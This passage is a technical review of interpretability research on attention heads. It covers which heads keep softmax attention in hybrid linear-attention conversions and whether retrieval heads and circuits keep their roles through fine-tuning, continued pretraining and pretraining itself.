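Bick and colleagues don't compare their ten heads with ten random ones. Tan and colleagues do make such a comparison, with larger numbers of heads. They scored the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B by activation patching on prompts that hide a number or code in a long text. For each prompt $x$ they made a copy $x'$ with a different answer hidden in it, and measured $m$, the logit of the right answer minus that of the other one. The score of head $h$ is the part of the possible change that replacing its output $O_h$ produces:

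$$\text{score}_h = \frac{m(x) - m(x;\ O_h \leftarrow O_h(x'))}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

They hold later attention outputs fixed, so the score approximates a head's direct effect. They then use path patching to find heads that act through the high-scoring ones. Finally, they combine these results with a similar score for general ability.

The ranking of heads is stable before conversion. A ranking from six prompts correlates at about 0.92 with one from 32 prompts, and the top 32 heads change little with text length, although individual ranks move. Ablating the top-ranked 1% or so of heads makes retrieval collapse, while ablating the same number at random has little effect. Tan and colleagues run all these checks on the dense model and never score the heads again in the hybrid, so their results show how well a choice of heads works but not whether each head kept its role.

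The table compares five ways of choosing which 112 heads, a quarter of the total, keep softmax attention. It gives accuracy on finding one hidden item and on harder multi-key prompts. The shorter texts have 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and the longer ones have 64,000 to 256,000.

| Choice of softmax heads | One item, shorter texts | One item, longer texts | Multi-key, shorter texts | Multi-key, longer texts |
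|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.63 | 62.62 | 27.35 | 13.67 |
| Random within each layer | 87.07 | 65.33 | 27.70 | 17.37 |
| Random across the model | 59.40 | 32.96 | 16.55 | 5.33 |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.13 | 65.22 | 35.10 | 15.97 |
| Highest-ranked across the model | 98.70 | 81.73 | 38.35 | 25.93 |

Choosing heads by the ranking scores 98.70, compared with 59.40 for choosing them at random across the model. But the random choice changes both which heads each layer keeps and how many. When every layer keeps the same number, the ranking beats a random choice by 4 points on single items in shorter texts and by 7 on multi-key prompts. On longer texts it makes no difference or does slightly worse. Much of the ranking's advantage therefore seems to come from giving more softmax heads to the right layers. A control that gave each layer as many softmax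 heads as the ranking does, but chose them at random, would separate the two effects. The study of frozen attention patterns used a control of this kind and found that the choice of heads within layers mattered.

### A wrong ranking or a missing layer?

Tan and colleagues also tried keeping fewer softmax heads: 56 at a ratio of seven linear heads to one softmax head, and about 45 at nine to one. At these ratios, choosing strictly by rank leaves some layers with no softmax heads, so they tried a second version that kept the best head in every layer and filled the remaining places by rank.

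| Linear to softmax heads | Selection | One item, shorter texts | One item, longer texts | Multi-key, shorter texts | Multi-key, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | Ranking only | 98.70 | 81.73 | 38.35 | 25.93 |
| 3:1 | At least one per layer | 96.27 | 83.91 | 36.45 | 25.20 |
| 7:1 | Ranking only | 81.40 | 58.07 | 17.90 | 18.67 |
| 7:1 | At least one per layer | 88.70 | 81.04 | 26.70 | 22.93 |
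| 9:1 | Ranking only | 89.12 | 60.58 | 18.65 | 14.50 |
| 9:1 | At least one per layer | 90.10 | 72.69 | 21.05 | 18.63 |

At 7:1, the rule raised accuracy on longer texts from 58.07% to 81.04%, though it moved at most 13 of the 56 softmax heads. Even at 9:1, slightly under half of the 28 layers had no softmax head without the rule. Chance may account for part of the gain, because results probably vary by several points between training runs. With the ranking alone, the 9:1 hybrid did better than the 7:1 hybrid on three of the four measures, although its 45 softmax heads are a subset of the other's 56. But the rule helped on all four measures at both ratios, which chance is unlikely to explain.

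One interpretation is that the ranking identified the wrong heads. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that testing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of heads with backups. The backups may also have scored low in the dense model but become necessary in the hybrid.

The other interpretation is that each layer needs some softmax attention, but it hardly matters which head provides it, since training could adapt whichever head is there. The earlier comparison favors this view for longer texts, where choosing the best head in each layer was no better than choosing one at random. A direct test would add a random softmax head, instead of the best one, to each layer that has none. Accuracy would rise just as much if almost any head will do, and less if the particular heads matter.

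On either interpretation, a head's value in the hybrid depends on which other heads keep softmax attention, and the static ranking doesn't reflect this. By their threshold, Tan and colleagues found only 29 heads critical to retrieval, 6.5% of the total, and described about 91% as safe to convert to linear attention. Yet converting 90% cut accuracy on multi-key prompts in shorter texts from 38.35% to 18.65%, even though the 45 remaining softmax heads were enough to include all 29. Tan and colleagues suggest that the scores may be incomplete, or that the training may not be good enough to preserve the model's abilities with so few softmax heads.

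### Scoring layers inside a changed model

If importance depends on what else has been converted, it makes sense to measure it in a partly converted model. Lan and colleagues compare several ways to measure the importance of whole layers. HALO, an earlier method, replaces one softmax layer at a time and measures the damage, much like a static ranking from single ablations. KL-guided layer selection (Li and colleagues, 2025) instead restores one softmax layer at a time to a model that otherwise has only linear attention, trains each version briefly, and scores the layer by how closely the predictions match the teacher's.

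Like other tests that remove one component at a time, HALO would rank redundant layers too low, though KL-guided selection should detect them. HALO should also detect layers that are useful only together, as when one gathers information and the other aggregates it, which KL-guided selection would miss.

Lan and colleagues' own method, FlashMorph, considers all layers at once. They first train a linear replacement for every layer, then combine the outputs of both versions with a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

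$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, H_{\text{softmax}} + (1 - \alpha)\, H_{\text{linear}}$$

All gates start at 1, which reproduces the original model. They freeze every other weight and train the gates together on texts that contain ten hidden passkeys. The loss adds two terms, the difference between the model's hidden states and the teacher's where the model recalls a passkey, and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the gates. The layers with the highest gate values keep softmax attention. The method resembles Nam and colleagues' head gates, except that closing a gate switches a layer to linear attention instead of turning it off.

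The methods often disagree about which 7 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers to keep. When the replacement is Gated Linear Attention, HALO and KL-guided selection choose no layers in common. Two random lists of seven would share 1.75 layers on average, and would share none only one time in ten. The rank correlation between the two methods' rankings of all 28 layers is about 0.40. With Gated DeltaNet, their lists share three layers. Switching between the two kinds of linear attention also changes each method's list by one or two layers, so the layers worth keeping depend partly on what replaces the others.

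The next table shows how well the resulting hybrids extracted facts from documents, averaged over three tasks. The original model scored 67.9.

| Selection method | Lightning Attention | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced layers | 58.1 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| HALO | 68.1 | 53.1 | 67.9 |
| KL-guided selection | 54.5 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| FlashMorph | 68.1 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

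FlashMorph has the highest or joint highest score in each column, while both methods that treat layers one at a time sometimes do worse than even spacing. KL-guided selection measures layers inside a heavily altered model and still fails in two of the three cases, so measuring them this way is not enough if the method doesn't account for how the retained layers work together. FlashMorph's choice of data also helps, but doesn't seem to fully explain its results. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, FlashMorph beat both HALO and KL-guided selection even when Lan and colleagues trained the gates on ordinary text, and the passkeys added another 2 to 3 points.

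But joint scoring doesn't always choose better layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, HALO's layers did better than FlashMorph's on two of three retrieval tests. On one of those two, average accuracy was about 66% with HALO and 39% with FlashMorph. PostNAS, a search that takes much more compute, found one fixed list of layers that scored 65.7, 68.5 and 67.7 with the three kinds of linear attention. So a fixed list can work well with different replacements if the search tested layers in combination.

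FlashMorph also doesn't account for adaptation, because its gates reflect how much each layer matters while all weights are frozen, and distillation later changes those weights. In the experiments on frozen attention patterns, the score that better predicted immediate damage gave a slightly worse model after further training, and the same could happen here.

### Replacements that do nothing

Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, found that a hybrid can perform almost as well as its teacher even when the linear parts have not taken over the work of the attention they replaced. They examined models converted by LoLCATs, a method in which every layer combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens, 64 in their own versions. They switched off one part at a time and measured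 average accuracy on six common tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Active parts | Mistral-7B (% of original) | Llama-3-8B (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Window and linear attention | 95.93 | 94.71 |
| Window only | 96.04 | 92.26 |
| Linear attention only | 50.95 | 47.04 |
| No attention | 50.39 | 47.91 |

In the Mistral hybrid, the linear part contributed nothing to the average score. It also contributed nothing in a Llama-3.1-8B model that LoLCATs' own developers released, which kept 97% of the original's performance with both the linear part and the window, and 98% with the window alone. In Llama-3-8B, the linear part added about 2.5 points.

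The window-only results are the most informative. The collapse with linear attention alone is harder to interpret. Benfeghoul and colleagues apply linear attention only to tokens outside the window, so removing the window may also have left the model unable to attend to the most recent tokens. These tests also rarely require information from far back in the text, so linear attention that is useless on them might still help with long documents.

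The training objective is a likely cause. LoLCATs trains the combined output of the window and the linear attention to match the original attention, and the window alone can achieve most of that match. When Benfeghoul and colleagues trained linear attention to match the original output by itself, it reached 69.20% of Mistral's performance before the final fine-tuning, compared with 51.88% when trained alongside the window. One remedy they propose is to switch off the window at random during training, so that the model can't rely on it alone.

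Such a model has come to rely almost entirely on softmax attention to nearby tokens, but an engineer couldn't tell this from the overall score alone. Nor does the score show which part of the model now performs a given function, or whether the tests required that function. The same caution applies to Bick and colleagues' experiments, where the hybrid with no softmax heads matched the teacher on the knowledge tasks.

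### Hybrids trained from scratch

In models trained as hybrids from the start, heads acquire their roles with linear attention already around them. Qiao and colleagues trained small hybrids in which softmax attention layers alternate with layers that need less compute, using either a sliding window or one of three kinds of linear attention. They then restricted one type of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Restricting the softmax layers made predictions on long texts much worse in every hybrid, but restricting the other layers hardly mattered, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose state can in principle carry information from any distance.

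This fits Zeng and colleagues' results, because a linear layer can build a query from a question at the end of the prompt without retaining information from much earlier.

The neighboring layers did affect how quickly retrieval heads formed. In models with 217 million parameters, Qiao and colleagues identified the two strongest retrieval heads at the end of training and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. They measured how widely each head spread its attention when it should have been finding the needle, and how far its query and key matrices were from their final values. Both measures fell much more slowly when the other layers had a window of 2,048 tokens than when they had smaller windows or linear attention.

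Their explanation is that a large window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the softmax layers attend further back. To estimate how much training would favor attending further back, they measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's predictions depend on tokens at different distances. The influence was still considerable between 512 and 2,048 tokens, but low and flat beyond that. The delay appears to be temporary, since the different hybrids performed similarly on long texts after enough training. The largest model they trained had only 0.66 billion parameters, and they traced just two heads per model.

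Qiao and colleagues also compared softmax attention in separate layers with softmax attention in some heads of every layer, with the rest using windows of 128 tokens. The two designs ended up about equally good, although the second was slower to learn to use long contexts. In Tan and colleagues' conversions, however, the choice of which heads kept softmax attention made a large difference. When a model is trained from scratch, retrieval heads can form wherever softmax attention is available. A converted model starts with heads that already work and has much less training in which to replace any it loses.

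## Do heads keep their roles through fine-tuning and continued training?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it follows instructions, handles longer texts or gets better at a subject such as math. This keeps the architecture but can change every weight, so labels and rankings of the base model's heads may not hold for the further-trained model. Heads that copy from the context mostly continue to do so, but it is less certain that the model's output depends on them as much as before.

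### Retrieval heads in base models and their variants

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the copying score for retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and used it to compare base models with models derived from them. They ran about 600 needle tests on each model. The variants of Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B had undergone continued pretraining on long texts. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested Mixtral, which its developers probably made by duplicating the feed-forward parts of Mistral-7B and training the result.

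The heads' scores in a base model and its variant had a Pearson correlation above 0.8, while the correlation between models from different families was below 0.1. The low correlation is weak evidence about how the families retrieve information, because head numbers are arbitrary and head 5 of layer 10 need not do the same thing in two independently trained models. But it does make architecture alone an unlikely explanation for the high correlations.

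Heads could have changed despite a correlation of 0.8. Between 45% and 73% of the heads in each model never copied a needle token, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, so the correlation depends mainly on a few strong heads. The correlation would also be perfect if training had doubled every head's score.

### Two hundred billion tokens of further training

Wu and colleagues describe the later training of their variants as small in scale. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger run in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They trained Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads, on 200 billion tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Long documents made up three quarters of the data. At each checkpoint, they ranked the heads by copying score and compared the ranking with that of the previous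 checkpoint.

| Training interval (billions of tokens) | Top-30 heads in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random lists of 30 would share about 0.9 heads on average. The table compares only neighboring checkpoints, but we can use it to find the minimum overlap between the first and last lists. The top 30 lost 6, 1, 2, 2 and 2 heads at successive checkpoints, so at least 17 of the original 30 were still there at the end. The true number is probably higher, because a head near the cutoff can drop out and return.

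The early losses are probably real and not measurement noise, since later intervals of up to 50 billion tokens replaced only one or two heads. One possible cause is that Liang and colleagues changed the position encoding's settings for the longer context, which alters how every head's queries and keys depend on distance. The model also learned most of what the needle test measures in this period, scoring close to the maximum on the standard version by 20 billion tokens.

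The list of retrieval heads stayed mostly the same, but the average copying score of the original heads rose, and more heads passed the threshold of 0.1. Liang and colleagues propose using these scores to monitor training, because the average score had a correlation of 0.90 with results on RULER, a long-context benchmark. That correlation comes from six checkpoints, though, and almost anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with an improving benchmark.

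### New retrieval heads with frozen matrices

A head can also become a retrieval head while its query, key, value and output matrices stay the same. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of short sequences, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of about 262,000 tokens each. To compare many narrow heads with a few wide ones, they trained three designs with the same number of attention parameters, three times each. They also repeated the long-context stage with all four attention matrices frozen in every head.

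The next table shows how many heads had a copying score of at least 0.1 in the six layers that attend to the full context. Each number is a total over the three runs of a design.

| Heads per layer | Before long-context training | Kept after full training | Total after full training | Total after training with frozen matrices | In both trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 narrow | 12 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
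| 8 medium | 25 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| 4 wide | 15 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Full training preserved 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads and added 14. Based on the counts for each run, at least 10 of those 14 also passed the threshold when their matrices were frozen, so most of the new retrieval heads didn't need new matrices. Changes in their input could be enough, as with the frozen heads in BLOOM that began to attend elsewhere when Schallon retrained other heads.

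Two details of the experiment make this result less certain. Tokui and colleagues kept training the factors that rescale each head's queries and keys, so the frozen heads were not completely fixed. When they evaluated the models from before long-context training, they also enlarged the queries at later positions to help the models handle longer texts. A different adjustment might have revealed more or fewer retrieval heads at that stage.

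Extra retrieval heads did not always improve retrieval. In the models with narrow heads, long-context training with frozen matrices raised the total number of retrieval heads from 12 to 21 but left the average RULER score almost unchanged. In one run, the number of retrieval heads rose from 3 to 8 while the score fell from 28.4 to 23.2. RULER includes tasks other than finding a needle, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, a head can start attending to the right tokens without making the model noticeably better at using a long text.

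### One circuit in four models

To find out whether heads still do the same job, researchers need to test how they affect the model's answers. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using a task in which the model has to remember what is in which box. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gets 66% right, and chance is 14%. Two versions of the model fine-tuned for arithmetic get 82%, although their fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes.

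Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. (They count a head more than once if it works at several positions.) It has four groups:

- Five *Structure Readers* work at the first mention of the box and attend mostly to the phrase that describes it.
- Twenty *Position Detectors* work at the box's second mention, in the question. They use this information to work out where the right object is in the list.
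- Seven *Position Transmitters* carry that position to the last token.
- Forty *Value Fetchers* use the position in their queries to attend to the object, and copy it to the output.

They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, and mean-ablated all the others. The feed-forward layers stayed in place.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only Llama's 72 heads |
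|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero in every model, so the old circuit clearly still works. It retains 88% or 89% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic models, but that figure overstates how complete it is. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit reproduces only 7 of these in Goat and 6 in FLoat. More than half of the improvement depends on heads outside it.

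Prakash and colleagues also searched for a circuit in each arithmetic model from scratch. Each search found 175 heads, which they describe as roughly a superset of Llama's 72, but only 54 of the 72 reappear in the same group in both Goat and FLoat. In each model, 13 of the 40 Value Fetchers are missing from that group. In Goat, five of those 13 appear among the Position Transmitters instead. Both groups work at the last token and a head can belong to either or both, so these five may have changed roles, or the search may just have grouped them differently.

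Prakash and colleagues conclude from the larger circuits in the arithmetic models that fine-tuning adds components. But they started with 200 candidate heads in those models and only 90 in Llama, then removed the unhelpful ones, so part of the difference in size comes from the search. When they kept only Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama-7B, accuracy was 0.77, higher than with Llama's own circuit or the intact model. The additional heads could therefore already help before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have made more use of them.

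Each group kept its function. Prakash and colleagues tested this by inserting a group's output from one prompt into another. If the first prompt's answer is "cup", the Value Fetchers' output makes the model answer "cup" even when the second prompt has no cup in it. The output of the Position Detectors and Transmitters makes the model name the object in the second prompt that has the same place in the list as "cup" had in the first. The same heads had the same kind of effect in all four models, but the Value Fetchers' effect was more reliable after fine-tuning. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from Goat into Llama on the same prompt gave Llama Goat's accuracy, so the improvement must already be present in those outputs. It could come from the heads' own matrices or from receiving better information about the object's position.

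### Connections change more than components

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that conclusions from such cases may not apply when a model has to learn a task it does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic problems, making two to four passes through 1,600 to 4,000 examples per task. Accuracy rose from 18% to about 80% at adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, and from 16% to as much as 93% at continuing number sequences.

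At each of a series of checkpoints, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affected the output, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then measured how fast the circuit changed:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,C}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of connections that entered or left the circuit during the $i$-th interval between checkpoints, $n$ is the number of intervals, and $C$ is the number of connections in the first circuit. The same formula gives a rate of change for components, which include heads and feed-forward layers. In the three tasks the paper highlights, connections changed two to three times as fast as components.

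Connections also changed faster under other fine-tuning methods, including training all the weights, and in two larger models. The changes became smaller as accuracy rose. Most of the connections that changed were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed.

Part of the gap between connections and components comes from the definition of the circuit, which keeps a component as long as one of its connections remains. If a head has five connections in the circuit and each has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, half of them disappear on average, but the head drops out only about 3% of the time. Even random variation in the scores would therefore make connections look less stable than heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on equivalent data can select different connections in a model whose weights haven't changed.

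Wang, Hu and colleagues checked how stable their circuits were by altering some of the prompts. Circuits in the trained models, both before and after fine-tuning, were more stable than those in a model with random weights. This is reassuring, but to tell how much of the change during training is noise, we would need to compare it with the change between two sets of prompts at a single checkpoint.

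A second experiment suggests that the changes are at least partly real. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, and gave more trainable parameters to the five layers in which connections had changed most. Accuracy on numbers up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers received the extra parameters. On sequences it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. They also set separate learning rates for the chosen layers, which may have contributed to the higher accuracy. The experiment tested whole layers, so it doesn't show that any particular head had acquired new connections.

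### New heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found more change in which heads the circuit includes. They compared Qwen2.5-Math models with versions trained to reason by distillation, meaning supervised training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. On competition math problems, they estimated each connection's effect with the same gradient method as Wang, Hu and colleagues, and kept the top 5,000 as the circuit. The distilled model's circuit included about two thirds of the heads in the original model's circuit and all of its feed-forward layers. It also included many heads that were not in the original circuit.

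To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues zero-ablated 5 to 10 of them. They did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit. The table shows the percentage of questions the distilled models answered correctly. AIME and AMC are math competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Distilled model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
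|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads from the old circuit only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Heads from the old circuit only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, ablating the new heads lowered every score. But ablating the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more, so those heads evidently still mattered. In the larger model, ablating the new heads raised three of the four scores. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the AIME differences are small. The ablations are weak evidence that the new heads are the ones responsible for reasoning.

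The two circuits also come from different text. Park and colleagues built each one from prompts that included the start of a typical answer from that model, such as "To determine the" for the original and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the distilled version. Some heads may be in only one circuit because they respond to the wording. In the same study, Qwen3-8B's circuit contained many more heads when its written chain of thought was switched off, even though the weights were the same, so circuits can differ without any training.

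### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues also extracted a circuit every 100 steps while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B themselves in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to math problems. The other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to each problem and training favors those that score better than the rest.

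Supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuit, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer, and they entered and left the circuit during training. Their number rose and fell with the model's reward, and the final set overlapped little with the heads that supervised fine-tuning added. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries heads and keeps those that raise the reward.

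Some heads may enter and leave the circuit simply because they are close to the cutoff, where a slight change in their effect is enough to move them across it. The size of the weight updates may matter too, since the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times that of the main GRPO run. But update size can't explain everything, because in Llama-3.2-1B the gap between the learning rates was even wider and GRPO still brought in many heads after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama had more math to learn than Qwen. If so, the contrast between the two training methods depends on the starting model.

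The heads from supervised fine-tuning appear to have the larger causal effect. Ablating about ten of them sharply reduced accuracy on every benchmark, often to almost zero. But this doesn't show that they are specialized for math. In the distilled 1.5B model, ablating a few heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all four scores in the table to zero, so removing some small groups of heads can disable a model of this size altogether.

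Park and colleagues took the heads that GRPO added and changed their strength in the original model. Halving the output of those that appeared after 100 training steps on grade-school problems lowered that model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 63. These heads already affected the model's answers before GRPO. As with the additional heads in Goat's circuit, a head can be involved in a task before it joins the circuit.

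### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things after different kinds of training.

| Study | Further training | What the researchers compared | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Long texts, chat fine-tuning or conversion to several experts | Copying scores | Correlation above 0.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 200 billion tokens, mostly long documents | Top 30 heads by copying score | 24 to 29 heads between checkpoints |
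| Tokui and colleagues | 8 billion tokens in long sequences | Heads with a copying score of at least 0.1 | 51 of 52 heads |
| Prakash and colleagues | Arithmetic | Circuits from path patching | 54 of 72 heads |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Up to 4,000 arithmetic problems, 2 to 4 passes | Top 5% of connections | Components more than connections |
| Park and colleagues | Distillation from a reasoning model | Top 5,000 connections | About two thirds of heads |

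A copying score measures a single head, so it doesn't fall when other heads improve, but a head can drop out of a fixed-size circuit for that reason alone. If the circuit always contains 5,000 connections, every connection that enters must displace another. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer before and after training, while several others grow from 0.5 to 2. The first head's contribution hasn't changed, but it may no longer be in the circuit. A circuit could therefore keep only two thirds of its heads even if few of the rest lost their function. The damage from ablating the "old" heads in Park and colleagues' smaller model also suggests this.

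The copying score, by contrast, reflects only attention, so it can stay the same when training changes what the head writes or how later layers respond. A stable list of top retrieval heads is good evidence that the heads still attend to the right tokens, but the model could have come to depend on some of them much more than on others.

Heads may also change more when the model has more to learn. The most stable results come mainly from copying, which the base models could already do, while the largest changes come from arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Prakash and colleagues tested their models on the same task with the same measure. Vicuna was hardly better than Llama at tracking boxes, and the old circuit accounted for 97% of Vicuna's accuracy. The two models that improved by 16 points relied more on heads outside it. Three fine-tuned models are too few to establish a pattern, and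 across the other studies the measure changes along with the task. Measuring copying scores and connections in the same model, before and after it learns a difficult task, would help to separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

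## Can a function persist while the heads that carry it change?

After more training, a model may solve a task with the same algorithm even though different heads carry out its steps. Claims about the algorithm are easy to confuse with claims about its carriers, the particular heads that perform each step. In a Mary-and-John sentence, for example, the model may still detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name, even if head 4.6 no longer does the copying.

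If an engineer swaps heads 4 and 9 of one layer, moving all four matrices of each, the model gives the same answers as before, because the layer only adds up its heads' outputs. The model's algorithm has not changed, but any earlier description of head 4 now applies to head 9. Training doesn't swap heads this neatly, but it can weaken an ability in one head while strengthening it in another.

### Heads that trade roles during training

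The best-known study of this question is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had released 154 checkpoints of each model from a training run of 300 billion tokens. The study covered four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, giving a later end year for a war that began in 1732, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject.

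In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head. Successor heads make the model more likely to output "Friday" in response to "Thursday", for example, and they help with the task about years. Head 5.9 lost this behavior toward the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

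The scores behind these labels measure what a head would write if it attended to a given token. They are computed from the head's value and output matrices, the model's earliest processing and the unembedding. So unlike the changes in BLOOM's frozen heads, these changes can't come from a different input in the middle of the network. Because the scores don't use attention, however, they don't show whether head 4.6 stopped attending to names. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may have helped keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

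A similar handover occurs in Pythia-14M, a much smaller model with only 24 heads. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how it distinguishes the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between the model's vectors for such a word in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Setting the query and key matrices of head 3.1 to zero hurt these predictions earlier in training, while doing the same to head 3.2 hurt them later. Disabling both heads hurt them more consistently throughout. Rivière and Trott call this handover "passing the baton".

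The two heads are not interchangeable, though. When Rivière and Trott put words such as "kind of" between the adjective and the noun, head 3.1 still attended to the adjective, but head 3.2 attended mainly to "of". In the original sentences the adjective always comes just before the noun, so head 3.2 could take over there without being able to do everything head 3.1 did. Rivière and Trott measured the effect of ablation only on the original sentences, so it is unknown whether ablation made the model worse at phrases like "marinated kind of lamb".

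### Is it still the same algorithm?

To test whether the Mary-and-John algorithm persisted, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads again at each checkpoint they examined, instead of following a fixed list. They then used path patching to calculate, for each step of the algorithm, how much of the effect came from heads of the expected kind:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{expected kind}} |\text{effect}_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all heads}} |\text{effect}_h|}$$

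In the last step, for example, Name Movers and copy suppression heads should account for most of the direct effect on the answer. Their share stays the same if one Name Mover stops working and another takes over its whole contribution, but it should fall if the model switches to a different method.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. None fell sharply when individual heads changed roles.

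This is good evidence that the same broad method persisted, but the test could miss smaller changes. At a share of 50%, half of a step's effect comes from heads the description doesn't cover. The criterion for heads that detect the repeated name is also loose, because any head with an above-average score is a candidate, subject to a manual check. The researchers applied the test to only one of their four tasks, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more methods, might give different results.

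The algorithm also varies somewhat between models. Pythia-160M doesn't use the heads that attend from a repeated name to its earlier copy, while the larger models do. Copy suppression heads follow the same rule in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, but they make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small and more likely in the Pythia models, where they mainly lower the wrong name's score.

Tigges and colleagues also tracked which heads and feed-forward layers belonged to each circuit. Components entered and left throughout training, although each circuit gradually came to resemble its final form. Membership changed less in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Some of this turnover may again come from components near the cutoff, since each circuit was the smallest the search found that reached 80% of the model's performance.

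### When copying hurts

These measurements begin only after every kind of head has appeared in the circuit. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked at an earlier stage, when Pythia models do worse than chance. At step 2,000, about 4 billion tokens into training, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name to the repeated one on only 31.7% of Mary-and-John prompts. Its prediction error on ordinary text was falling steadily at the time.

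Dahiya and Blondin suspected that heads copying the repeated name made the models' answers worse. They replaced each head's output at the final token with its average on prompts in which no name occurs twice. They selected heads that improved the answer when replaced individually, then tested the same set on new names and sentences. The table shows how much replacing these heads raised the logit of the right name relative to the repeated one, at the checkpoint where each model's accuracy was lowest.

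| Pythia model | Heads replaced | Improvement in logit difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, official release | 21 of 144 | 0.804 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| 160M, separate training run | 12 of 144 | 0.180 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | 0.285 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | 0.381 | 0.165 to 0.640 |

The evidence is strongest for the official 160M model. On another set of prompts, replacing its 21 selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing any of 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers changed it by at most 0.056. In the separate training run, replacing the best of the similar sets worked almost as well as replacing the selected set.

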